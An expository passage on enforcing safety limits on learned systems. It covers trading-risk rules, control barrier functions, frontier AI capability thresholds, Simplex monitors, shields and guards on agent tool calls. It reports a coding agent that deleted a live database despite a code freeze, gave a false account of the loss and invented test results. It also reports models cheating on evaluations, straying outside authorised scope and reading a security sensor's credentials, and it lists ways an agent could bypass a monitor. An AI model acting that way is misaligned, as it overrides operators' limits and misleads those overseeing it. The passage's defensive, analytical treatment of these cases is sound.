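US securities law already requires checks of this kind. Some brokers used to let customers send orders straight to an exchange under the broker's name, unchecked. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) explains why the agency banned this with Rule 15c3-5. A faulty program might send 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If people took two minutes to notice, the program would send 120,000 orders worth $720 million in that time. This is the overshoot calculation again, and at that rate a trip that waits for a person is too slow.

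The rule (Code of Federal Regulations, 2011) requires a broker to have automatic controls that reject any order that would take a customer, or the broker itself, past a preset limit. The controls must be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control", with narrow exceptions, and the broker must review them at least once a year. The rule doesn't set the dollar amounts, but the SEC expects a broker to base each customer's limit on that customer's business, finances and trading patterns, and to keep it up to date.

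Some firms wanted to count only completed trades and block further orders once those trades had passed the limit. The SEC required firms to count orders as they were entered, because exposure can build up faster than trades complete. A refund service should likewise deduct each refund from the allowance when the agent requests it. It has to check the allowance and deduct the refund in one step. Otherwise, 100 copies of the agent could all read the same remaining $30 and each get a $30 refund approved, exceeding the limit by $2,970.

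The SEC lets brokers count an unfilled order at less than its full value if a reliable model indicates that few such orders lead to trades. This discount is based on past behaviour, so it makes less sense for a learned agent.

A broker that deals with several exchanges may not be able to keep one shared total. The SEC lets it divide a customer's $1,000,000 limit into fixed limits of $200,000 at each of five exchanges, but doesn't let it raise one limit because another is partly unused. A company could divide its refund allowance among the copies of an agent in the same way. The copies would need no shared counter and their refunds couldn't exceed the total, but a busy copy would sometimes have to stop while others had money left.

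Brokers must also reject orders that look like mistakes. One of the SEC's examples is a person who means to buy 2,000 shares at $2 but enters 2 shares at $2,000. Both orders total $4,000, so a dollar limit would not distinguish them. The broker can catch the error only by comparing the order's price with the market price. The equivalent check for the refund agent is to compare each refund with what the customer paid.

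Such failures still happen under the rule, which was already in force in 2012 when Knight Capital's account limit was not connected to the program that sent its orders. FINRA continues to find firms that set limits too loose for their business, leave some types of order out of their price checks, or raise a limit for the day without making sure that it returns to its old value. It recommends reversing temporary changes automatically and testing regularly that the blocks work.

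Checking the limit before each action prevents the system from overshooting it, and for an agent that sends money this is usually worth the small delay. The check works only if the limit is on the right quantity and the agent can't alter the check.

### Limits for systems that vary continuously

A robot arm moves continuously, so a program can't approve its actions one at a time, and a sudden stop may be dangerous. For such machines, control engineers use a method that follows the same reasoning as the trip setting. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (Ames, Xu and colleagues, 2016) presents an early version, developed with cars in mind. It defines safety as staying inside a set of permitted states, so a machine that starts inside the set must never leave it.

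The method needs a function *h*(*x*) of the machine's state *x* that is positive inside the permitted set and zero at its edge, so that it works as a measure of the remaining margin. The state changes at the rate *f*(*x*) + *B*(*x*)*u*, where *f* is what the machine would do without a command and *B* describes the effect of a command *u*. In the notation of *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026), every command has to satisfy

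∇*h*(*x*)ᵀ (*f*(*x*) + *B*(*x*)*u*) ≥ −*α* *h*(*x*)

The left side is the rate at which the margin changes. The inequality lets the margin shrink at a rate of at most *α* times its current value, where *α* is a positive number that the engineer chooses. If there is always a permitted command that satisfies the inequality, *h* is called a control barrier function. A safety filter then replaces any command from the learned controller that breaks the inequality with the nearest one that satisfies it.

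Suppose an arm must stay at least 0.5 metres from a person who is standing still. The margin *h* is the distance minus 0.5, and it shrinks at the arm's speed *v*. With *α* = 2 per second, the inequality becomes *v* ≤ 2*h*. The learned controller commands 1.5 metres per second. At a distance of 1.5 metres, the margin is 1 metre and the filter allows up to 2 metres per second, so the command passes unchanged. At 0.75 metres, the margin is 0.25 metres and the filter cuts the speed to 0.5 metres per second. The arm slows as it approaches and, in theory, never comes closer than 0.5 metres.

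This is gentler than a trip, which does nothing until the reading reaches the setting and then stops everything. A refund service could similarly let its agents pay out no more than a tenth of the remaining allowance each minute. AWS recommends a rougher version, in which software slows an agent as it nears its budget and keeps a hard cutoff for runaway sessions.

The guarantee depends on the equations being right. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) finds that a machine disturbed by something outside the model may leave the original set but still stays within a somewhat larger one. If the person walks towards the arm at 0.2 metres per second and the filter doesn't account for it, the arm ends up retreating at the same speed, but 0.4 metres from the person instead of 0.5. An engineer who expects this can set the limit at 0.6 metres, adding a 0.1 metre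 margin like the allowance for measurement error in a trip setting.

Sometimes no command satisfies the inequality. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) derives ways to check in advance, for one class of systems, whether a safety rule conflicts with the limits of the machine's motors. In the example, an arm that moves at 2 metres per second with 1 metre of margin left has to brake at 4 metres per second squared to follow the rule. If its motors can manage only 3, the filter has no safe command to choose. The engineer then has to pick a smaller *α* so that the arm starts slowing down earlier, just as the company with 100 refund agents has to reduce their rate.

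Control barrier functions suit learned controllers for robots and vehicles, because the equations of physics describe how an action changes the safety margin. They are much less useful for an agent that sends e-mails and deletes files, because no equation describes how an e-mail changes that margin, and a single deletion can use up all of it at once.

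## Capability thresholds for frontier models

Companies that build frontier models, the most capable ones at any time, have to limit what a model could do as well as what it does. A model that can break into well-defended computers is dangerous before it has broken into any, because a thief could copy its parameters and run it without the developer's limits. Protection based on capability thresholds has five parts:

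1. a threshold, set at a named level of ability
2. a test meant to show that a model is getting close to it
3. a margin between the result that triggers a warning and the threshold itself
4. an interval between tests
5. a response that the developer promises in advance.

The margin serves the same purpose as the gap between a trip setting and a hard limit. Unlike a trip, however, the response depends on a decision by the developer's own managers.

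### Anthropic's first policy

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (2023) filled in all five parts. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Anthropic described each level as an if-then rule: if a model shows certain dangerous abilities, the company will not deploy it or train more powerful ones until certain safeguards are in place.

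Claude 2, Anthropic's model at the time, was at level 2. A model would reach level 3 if access to it substantially raised the risk of a deliberate catastrophe, compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it succeeded half the time on a list of tasks related to copying itself and surviving without human help. A catastrophe meant something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

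The definition covered anything the model could do after further work, such as fine-tuning or improving its prompts and tools, that cost less than 1% of the cost of training it. This was a sensible precaution because anyone who stole the model could do the same work, and a new harness alone can greatly raise a model's score.

Anthropic promised to test its models after every fourfold increase in "effective compute". This is roughly the amount of computing a model would have needed if training methods had not improved, so it counts better methods as well as more computing. The company would also test every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools.

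The margin was sixfold in effective compute, so if a model would become dangerous at 600 units, the tests should flag it at 100. A model at 99 units would pass, but the next test would come within a fourfold increase in compute, by 396 units, well before 600. The remaining factor of about 1.5 let training continue while staff ran the tests.

If a model reached a test's threshold and the next level's safeguards were ready, Anthropic would apply them and continue training. If the safeguards weren't ready, it would pause training and study the risk. If a model had already passed the next level, the company would lock access to the model's parameters and its leaders would consider deleting them. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

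The number six was the weakest part. Anthropic could calculate how far training had advanced since the last test, but nobody had built a model at the dangerous level, so nobody could check how far below that level the tests would trigger. The company wrote that no one could truly put an upper bound on a generative model's abilities.

### From a pledge to a conditional promise

| Version | Interval between assessments | Margin | If safeguards are not ready |
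|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (September 2023) | Fourfold effective compute, and every three months | Sixfold | Pause |
| 2.0 (October 2024) | Fourfold effective compute, or six months of accumulated improvements | Informal estimates | Do not train or deploy |
| 3.0 (February 2026) | A public risk report every three to six months | No number | Delay only in certain competitive situations |

According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic lengthened the three-month testing interval in 2024 because it had pushed teams to run frequent evaluations at the expense of more thorough ones. The changelog also says that Anthropic dropped the sixfold margin because the science of evaluation was too immature to support a precise figure. Both reasons are believable, but a longer interval needs a wider margin, and Anthropic removed the figure that would have shown whether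 the margin was wide enough.

In the same revision, Anthropic stopped treating the self-copying tasks as an automatic trigger for stricter safeguards, because it had decided that this level of ability did not require them. That decision may well have been right, but a threshold gives less protection when the developer it binds can change it than when someone else controls it.

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still contained the pledge not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, similarly describes the original commitment as a promise to pause development and deployment if Anthropic could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

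Version 3.0 replaced that pledge with promises that depend on competitors. These cover "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines for now as models that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one. If Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained the catastrophic risk. It may end the delay earlier if it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If instead it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has good protection, it will delay until its own protection matches theirs.

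Anthropic (2026) explains the change with three problems:

- **The thresholds were ambiguous.** Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests could not establish that the risk was high either. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available before they ended.
- **Governments had moved slowly.** Anthropic had hoped that a model reaching a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, and this mostly did not happen.
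- **One company may be unable to provide the strictest safeguards.** Anthropic cites RAND, a US research organisation, which considers security against the most capable state attackers "currently not possible".

The argument behind these is that if a careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful developers set the pace, and the careful one loses its influence and its ability to do safety research on the newest models.

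Critics reply that Anthropic gave up the part of the policy that mattered most. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, reproduces a list of complaints from the policy advocate Nathan Calvin. One is that version 3.0 "abandons unilateral commitments to slow or stop" that applied when the company couldn't give enough assurance about risk. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered Calvin by listing sacrifices the company had made for safety, including delaying its Mythos model.

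Those choices are evidence that Anthropic sometimes holds back, but they don't replace a promise made in advance, which applies even when the company would rather continue. The competition argument is a fair reason not to promise an unconditional stop, but the new promise is weakest when several companies are close together. Amodei says the leading US companies are often only a few months apart (Mathur, *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*). Anthropic would therefore rarely have the clear lead that obliges it to wait.

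Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy adds disclosure requirements. Anthropic has to publish its reasoning about risk and, when a report on a highly capable model omits important information, obtain an outside review. Disclosure can embarrass a company into acting, but it doesn't by itself stop the company from developing or deploying a model.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, records four revisions between April and July. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists updated thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. Under version 3.0 of the policy, the chief executive and another senior official propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting a trust that helps oversee the company. The policy is therefore an overridable limit under the definition used for turbines and spending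 caps.

### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's equivalent is its Preparedness Framework, which has two main levels, High and Critical. For cyber-security, the levels depend on what a model can do with "zero-days", security flaws that a program's makers don't yet know about.

| Level | A model reaches it if it can do either of these |
|---|---|
| High | Develop working remote attacks on well-defended systems through zero-days; or give meaningful help with complex, stealthy intrusions into companies or industrial plants |
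| Critical | Find zero-days of every severity in many hardened, critical systems and develop working attacks without human intervention; or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal |

OpenAI defines High in a statement on cyber resilience and Critical in *Path to Astra* (2026). A person may still do much of the work with a High model, while a Critical model can do it without human help.

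This difference affects when the safeguards have to be ready. OpenAI requires stronger safeguards for a Critical model during development as well as before release, because the model might do damage by itself while staff are training and testing it. The Hugging Face break-in happened during a test, when the models mainly responsible had not been released.

Neither definition contains a number. People have to judge what counts as "many" systems or as "hardened", so it matters who they are. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relays a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company also began to revise the framework itself in August.

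OpenAI first treated a released model as High for cyber-security in February 2026 and classified one as Critical seven months later. A developer that tested every six months would have run only one or two scheduled tests in that time.

### How speed sets the margin

Suppose a developer tests a model at regular intervals and has some measure of ability that doubles at a steady rate. The worst case is a model that scores just below the warning level, because it then has a full interval to grow before anyone looks again. To prevent it from passing the threshold in that time, the developer has to set

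warning level = threshold / 2^(*T* / *D*)

where *T* is the interval between tests and *D* is the doubling time.

If the ability doubles every four months and the developer tests it every six, it can grow by a factor of 2^1.5, or 2.8, between tests. The warning level therefore has to be set at about 35% of the threshold. In January 2026 METR estimated that the length of tasks models could complete had doubled every 89 days among models released since 2024. At that rate, the ability can grow 4.1-fold in six months, and the warning level drops to about 24%.

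| Interval between tests | Warning level if ability doubles every four months | Warning level if it doubles every 89 days |
|---|---|---|
| One month | 84% | 79% |
| Three months | 59% | 49% |
| Six months | 35% | 24% |

These percentages are illustrative, not any developer's rule. They assume the developer can run the tests and act on the results instantly. If that takes another month, the ability has seven months to grow, and the 35% becomes 30%.

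When the margin is wide, as with a warning level at 24%, most models that trigger the warning will be far from dangerous, and managers who see several such warnings may start to discount them. Testing more often allows a narrower margin, but the tests may then be less thorough, as Anthropic found.

The larger difficulty is that the growth rate can change. If the doubling time fell from four months to two without anyone noticing, the ability could grow eightfold between six-monthly tests, and a model just under the 35% warning level at one test would reach about 2.8 times the threshold by the next.

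AI may have accelerated its own development at Anthropic. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* summarises a METR investigation, published in November 2026, into how much AI speeds up the company's research. METR estimated that AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a wide range of 1.3 to three times. It attributed most of the acceleration to AI doing AI research. Outsiders can't fully check the estimate because Anthropic removed some of the key findings from the public version.

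IT之家's *Anthropic警示* (2026), a Chinese news report, quotes a stock-market filing in which Anthropic warned that it had previously been slow to notice large increases in its research speed and might be again. A developer that learns of an acceleration late has been using the wrong *D* and too small a margin until then. It therefore makes sense to base *D* on the fastest plausible pace and to bring the next test forward whenever research speeds up.

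### When a model outgrows its test

METR's time horizon is probably the best-known measure of AI ability for which doubling is meaningful. METR estimates how long skilled people need for each task in a set, mostly in software, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. A model with a one-hour horizon completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person an hour. Anthropic and OpenAI don't use this measure in their thresholds, but it clearly shows what happens when a model's ability reaches the upper limit of what a test can measure.

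In May 2026, METR estimated that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours. METR gave only a lower bound because it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

Suppose a developer had set a threshold at 40 hours. With a four-month doubling time and tests every six months, the warning level would be 14 hours. From the reading for Mythos Preview, the developer could still conclude that the model had passed the warning level, but not whether it had also passed the threshold, because the model's true horizon could be 17 hours or 60.

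If the threshold were 100 hours, the warning level would be 35 hours, well above the highest reliable reading, so no result could trigger the limit with any confidence. A turbine set to trip at 1,980 rpm would have the same problem if its speed sensor only read up to 1,900.

Cheating makes the estimates even less certain. METR's estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored runs in which the model had cheated, and METR did not consider these figures robust. Scoring those runs as failures lowers the estimate, and is reasonable because a model that tricks the scoring program has not done the task. Scoring them as successes raises the estimate, and is also reasonable because the model has found and used a weakness that the people who wrote the test missed.

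The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, or more than four and a half doublings. At one doubling every four months, changing the scoring rule can shift the result as much as a year and a half of progress would. Under the hypothetical 40-hour threshold, the same model could be below the warning level or far above the limit, depending on the scoring rule.

If a model's capability is too high for a test to measure, the developer can treat the model as having crossed the threshold. This is the safest rule, but it may block every new frontier model until somebody builds a harder test. When a model cheats on the test, the equivalent rule is to use the highest estimate of its capability that the developer can't rule out.

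The other option is to collect different evidence, as OpenAI did for Astra's cyber skills. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. The test can't measure ability beyond a perfect score, and OpenAI suspected that Astra might have seen some of the answers in training. So it built a new test from 20 more recent flaws, then had experts assess Astra against a hardened browser and operating system. Astra found previously unknown flaws in both and combined them into working attacks.

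That worked because an attack either succeeds or fails within hours, and people can try it safely on their own machines. Nobody can test directly whether a model helps someone make a biological weapon, and the indirect trials are slow. The developer therefore has to decide how it will interpret a result beyond the test's range before a model produces one. Otherwise its managers, who are under commercial pressure to continue, can treat the lack of a clear answer as permission to do so.

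### What happened when models reached the thresholds

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. It had run the latest evaluations over the previous few days and reached this conclusion the night before, which is fast for a decision of this kind. Eleven days later, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still called the evidence preliminary. On 1 September, OpenAI named Astra its first Critical model.

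By then OpenAI had delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks, partly because of the Hugging Face incident, while it strengthened its safeguards. It began releasing the model two days after the announcement. A small group of testers received access to its most advanced cyber abilities first, and defenders were to receive wider access later. Other users received a version with stronger safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that these safeguards might sometimes interrupt legitimate work.

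OpenAI concluded that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. In one set of tests that tried to trick the models into giving forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. There are other filters besides the model's refusals, so the remaining 8.5% is not the share of attacks that would succeed in practice. However, OpenAI itself defined the threshold, ran most of the tests and judged whether the safeguards were good enough.

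In late September the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had shelved the October public release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, OpenAI cited the model as one it was holding back to gain more time to meet its safety standards. The company also said that it now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before public release.

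This is the clearest case of a company stopping a release, and the reported reason was the model's behaviour rather than a new level of ability. OpenAI had called the first Astra its most aligned model so far. In tests that tempted models to attack the surrounding security systems, Astra never tried, while GPT-5.6 Sol tried 56% of the time. Those good results evidently did not guarantee that the next version would behave as well, even though it had almost the same name.

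*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that a filing of 10 November put Anthropic past the threshold for AI research that doubles the pace of AI progress. The filing based this on the company's overall rate of progress and on "what we expect from future models". A day earlier, the published assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2, the company's newest released model, had concluded with some uncertainty that this model did not meet the threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR thought the company had already crossed it.

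These judgements can differ because the quantity is hard to measure. METR's estimate of a twofold acceleration falls right at the doubling threshold, and its range extends well to either side. METR also compared recent progress with a later period than version 3.0 does, and it did not attribute all of the acceleration to AI. Anthropic made the cautious choice by acting on what it expected instead of waiting for a model to cross the threshold. The same reasoning supports placing a warning level below a threshold.

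Version 3.0 lists what Anthropic plans to do at this level, including more ambitious security research, central records of all critical development work, systematic checks of its models' behaviour, and outside review. The list does not include an automatic stop.

On 30 November Anthropic went further and paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety measures could keep up, according to Eadicicco (2026) in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* adds that the company had put off the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic was holding itself to a higher standard. If the leading companies were as close together as he says, the promise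 in version 3.0 to delay probably did not apply, which would make Anthropic's decision voluntary.

So far, capability thresholds have mostly worked as conditions for adding safeguards. Because of them, Anthropic introduced its level 3 safeguards in May 2025 without being sure that its models needed them, and OpenAI held Astra back for weeks. Such conditions can be enough if the safeguards work and someone without a stake in the release checks them. But neither company has shown that reaching a threshold will stop it when its safeguards are inadequate and a competitor is close behind, which is the case the original pledge was for.

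Amodei now wants the law to provide that stop. Under his proposal, as Mathur describes it, government agencies or licensed outside organisations would test frontier models, and regulators could block their training, internal use or commercial release. The NRC already has comparable power over nuclear plants.

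## Keeping the limit out of the learned component's reach

Anthropic could loosen its capability thresholds because it controlled the policy that contained them. A running system can have the same weakness. If the purchasing agent can edit the file that holds its spending cap, the cap lasts only until something the agent reads or learns leads it to change the number.

Engineers who have to use a controller they can't fully check usually add a monitor that is small and simple enough to check thoroughly. The learned controller proposes an action, and the monitor compares it with a limit. If the action would break the limit, a simple fallback takes over. Because this protection doesn't depend on the learned controller, the controller can be as opaque as a language model and can even change quickly.

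### The Simplex architecture

Engineers call this arrangement the Simplex architecture. It is a form of run-time assurance, which means protecting a system while it operates. According to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), the unverified controller can be a neural network, a complicated program or a human pilot. The monitor checks for imminent violations, such as a predicted flight path into a hillside or a command that would strain the aircraft's structure. Engineers have to verify the monitor, the fallback controller and the switch between the two controllers. A Simplex system hands over control all at once, whereas a filter based on a control barrier function adjusts commands gradually.

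*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021) cites an early Simplex paper by Seto, Krogh, Sha and Chutinan about upgrading control software safely while it runs. An engineer can try a new controller on a working machine because a verified one is ready to take over, so the design suits systems that change quickly.

The hard part is deciding when to switch to the fallback. Like any safety trip, the monitor has to act before the system reaches the limit, but here the margin depends on what the fallback can still recover from, so the monitor's designers need to know how well the fallback performs as well as where the danger is.

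### Ground-collision avoidance in fighter aircraft

In this example, the pilot is the controller that nobody can verify. Pilots sometimes fly a sound aircraft into the ground because they are distracted, disoriented or unconscious. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, a page from the US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), attributes 75% of deaths in F-16 fighters to such crashes. AFRL and the manufacturer Lockheed Martin developed a system called Auto GCAS to prevent them.

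AFRL explains that Auto GCAS compares the aircraft's position and projected path with a digital map of the terrain and starts a recovery at the last moment it can still avoid a collision. The recovery is a fixed manoeuvre in which the aircraft rolls upright and pulls up.

A simplified calculation shows what "the last instant" means. Suppose an aircraft is diving at 45 degrees at 200 metres per second, so it loses 141 metres of height every second. If rolling upright takes one second, that costs 141 metres. Then the aircraft pulls up along an arc. If it can turn with an acceleration of 40 metres per second squared, about four times gravity, the arc has a radius of

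200² / 40 = 1,000 metres,

and the aircraft loses another 1,000 × (1 − cos 45°) ≈ 293 metres before it is level. The monitor has to act at least 434 metres above the ground, plus an allowance for errors in the map and the position. At 400 metres per second, the figure rises to about 1,450 metres. A trip at one fixed height would therefore be too late in a fast dive or needlessly early in a slow one. Early trips are a serious problem for fighter pilots, who often fly low on purpose and would probably want to switch off a system that kept interrupting them.

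Air Combat Command reports that the laboratory's tests, which ended in 2010, covered 103 flights and 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure. If the recoveries had been independent, this would give 95% confidence that fewer than about 0.18% of such recoveries fail. The true bound is looser because each flight included many recoveries, which weren't fully independent. By 2016 the Air Force had installed the software on more than 600 F-16s. AFRL credits it with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014.

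AFRL also says Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of these crashes. That figure is what the system should be able to do, and checking it would require a count of the crashes that happened anyway, as well as the saves. Counting saves also doesn't measure how often the system took over unnecessarily. But a warning alone could not have prevented some of the crashes. Edwards AFB describes a trainee who blacked out under high acceleration and survived because his F-16 recovered by itself.

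Auto GCAS isn't a hard limit for the pilot, because Defence Blog notes that the pilot can override it.

Engineers have since applied the Simplex idea to self-driving vehicles, mostly to prevent collisions and keep the vehicle on the road. A vehicle that avoids every collision can still end up where it can't usefully continue, so *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) adds a check on whether a command leaves the vehicle able to finish its journey. The vehicle must still be able to reach its checkpoints and avoid restricted areas, and it must have enough of its budget left.

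### A shield for a water tank

The Auto GCAS calculation is specific to flight. A shield, by contrast, is a monitor that a program derives from a formal rule and a rough model of the surroundings, so engineers can use the same method for many different machines. Shields already existed for ordinary systems when *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) applied them to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. It is the founding paper for shields on learned controllers.

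Their main example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. A learned controller opens and closes the inlet valve and tries to save energy. It doesn't know in advance how the water level affects the heater's consumption, but the engineers do know a few facts about the tank:

- An open valve lets in between 1 and 2 litres a second, and a closed one lets in nothing.
- Between 0 and 1 litre a second flows out.
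- After opening or closing, the valve has to stay that way for at least three seconds, to limit wear.
- The tank must never overflow or run dry.

The engineers write the rules in temporal logic, a notation for statements about time. G means "at every moment" and X means "one step later", with a step of one second. The rule against overflow is G(level < 100). The wear rule for closing is

G((open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close)).

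If the valve is open now and closed a second later, it must also be closed two and three seconds from now.

A monitor that shut the valve only when the tank was full would fail. Suppose the controller opens the valve at 95 litres. The wear rule requires the valve to stay open for three seconds, and in the worst case 2 litres a second flow in and nothing flows out, which would bring the level to 101 litres. By the time the level reaches 99, the monitor can only let the tank overflow or break the wear rule. The shield avoids this by preventing the valve from opening above 93 litres, since opening it at 94 could bring the level to 94 + 3 × 2 = 100.

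By the same arithmetic, an open valve has to close once the level passes 97 litres, because at 98 litres one more second of inflow could fill the tank. When the tank is nearly empty, the shield keeps an open valve open until the level reaches 4 litres, because a valve that closes has to stay closed while up to 3 litres drain away.

The program finds these numbers by treating the problem as a game. At each step, an imaginary opponent chooses the inflow and outflow, and the controller chooses what to do with the valve. For the tank, the game has 602 positions. The program works out every position from which the controller can obey the rules for ever, whatever the opponent does. The shield blocks actions that could lead to any other position and allows the rest, so the controller is still free to learn how to save energy.

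Engineers can put a shield before the learned controller, where it supplies a list of permitted actions, or after the controller, where it replaces any forbidden action with a safe one. If the shield comes after, the controller may never learn to avoid forbidden actions, because the shield prevents their consequences. Alshiekh and colleagues therefore keep the shield on after training. An operator shouldn't remove it just because there has been no overflow for a long time.

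The guarantee also depends on the model of the tank being accurate, so it can fail even if the learned controller hasn't changed. If a plumber fits a wider pipe that lets in 3 litres a second, opening the valve at 93 litres could bring the level to 102, and the shield would allow it.

Other researchers have since extended the method to groups of agents and to systems that can observe only part of their surroundings. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) cites this work and presents a method that calculates the shield during operation instead of beforehand. Probabilistic shields block an action only if its risk is too high, which helps when guarding against every possible outcome would leave the controller with no permitted action.

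### A code freeze that existed only as text

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an application with Replit's AI coding agent. He had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the program. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025) reports his claim that the agent deleted the application's live database despite his instructions not to change any code without permission. According to SFist (2025), the agent had also been instructed to show all proposed changes before making them.

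Both limits were sentences in the agent's input. The agent evidently still had the access it needed to delete the database, so no other part of the system stopped the command once the model produced it.

The agent then reported that the data was permanently lost. Lemkin tried a rollback anyway, and Vanlightly reports that it recovered the data. The Stack points out that Replit's own introductory documentation described the rollback feature as covering database changes. The agent had also reportedly invented test results. An operator who relies on an agent to obey a limit may be tempted to rely on its account of the damage too, but this agent broke the limit and then gave a wrong account.

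Most of this comes from Lemkin's own posts and screenshots. In some screenshots the agent wrote that it had "panicked", but the model produced that text after the deletion, and it is poor evidence of why the deletion happened.

Geeks Around Globe's *Replit AI Agent Deleted a Company’s Live Database* lists separating databases among Replit's fixes. If the agent works only on a development copy and has no password for the live database, the freeze holds no matter what the model produces.

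### Rules that run outside the model

If an agent does need access to a live system, the natural place for a monitor is the software that carries out the model's tool calls. *AgentSpec* (2025) introduces a small programming language for writing rules that this software enforces. Each rule has a trigger, a condition and a response. For example, when the agent starts a payment, if the amount is above a set value, the software asks the user to confirm. A rule can also respond by having the agent review its own conduct. That may improve the next step, but it isn't a hard limit because the model still decides what to do.

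Rules can conflict, so their order matters. In *Agentao* (2026), the software can allow a tool call, ask a person or deny the call. It can deny the most dangerous operations before it checks the ordinary rules, and a broad permission is not supposed to cancel a restriction on a particular task. For example, a company could let its agent send e-mail in general but stop it from mailing anyone while it works on the payroll.

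*NOMOS* (2026) turns a company's written policy into checks on tool calls. It has two types of rule, prohibitions and preconditions, which behave differently when a fact is missing. To prevent double refunds, a company could write the prohibition "block the refund if the record shows an earlier one". If the record fails to load, the software finds no earlier refund and lets the payment through. If the company instead writes the precondition "allow the refund only if the record shows no earlier one", the same fault blocks the payment. *NOMOS* prefers preconditions for rules about confirmation and authorisation.

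*NOMOS* also accepts the facts only from the results of real tool calls and the user's own messages, so an agent can't satisfy a rule by writing that the customer has agreed. Each confirmation works only once, so the agent needs a new one to retry a failed change.

An agent's tools limit how precise a rule can be. *Tether* (2026) gives the example of a rule against uploading any file that was copied from a confidential list and not rewritten since. If the agent has separate tools for copying and writing files, the software can follow the file from one call to the next. With a general command line, each action is a string of text and many different commands can copy the same file, so the software can only approximate the rule. An operator who wants firm rules should therefore give the agent a few narrow tools. Programming usually requires a command line, and in that case the operating system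 and the network have to enforce the limit.

External checks can reduce how much work an agent completes, as the LEANGUARD experiments showed, but *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) finds that they can also increase the number of completed tasks. In its test, the tools accept changes that company policy forbids, so an agent can corrupt the records without seeing an error and permanently ruin the task. A few lines of code that block the change let the agent try another route. The test grades the final state of the records, which favours a guard that enforces the same policy. An unrelated rule, such as a ban on certain websites, wouldn't increase task completion in this way.

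The delay depends on the type of check. Comparing an amount with a number should take a tiny fraction of the time the model needs for its next step. If the monitor uses a second language model to make a judgement, the delay is much longer.

Moving a rule out of the prompt doesn't help if the agent can get at it some other way, so an operator should check several things:

- Can the agent edit the file that holds the rule, or the program that applies it?
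- Can the agent write any of the facts that the rule uses?
- Can the agent stop the monitor or use its password? In the Hugging Face incident, the agents were able to read credentials for a security sensor.
- Can the agent act without passing the monitor, as Microsoft's repair agent did?

### The EU Machinery Regulation

EU law will soon require part of this separation in machines that learn. The Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), covers equipment with at least one moving part, with exceptions such as aircraft and most road vehicles, so it applies to a factory robot but not to an agent that only sends payments. Section 1.2.1 of its Annex III sets the requirements for control systems.

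The manufacturer has to set the limits of the safety functions as part of its risk assessment. A safety function protects people from a risk, for example by slowing a robot arm when somebody comes near. After that, neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard. The ban expressly covers the machine's learning phase. A robot may learn a quicker way to stack boxes, but it may not raise its own speed limit near people. This is close to a hard limit as defined for the turbine, though here the law also specifies who sets it.

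The section has further requirements for control systems with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that work with some autonomy:

- They must not make the machine act beyond its "defined task and movement space".
- They must allow software that performs safety functions to record data about its safety decisions, and the data must remain available for a year.
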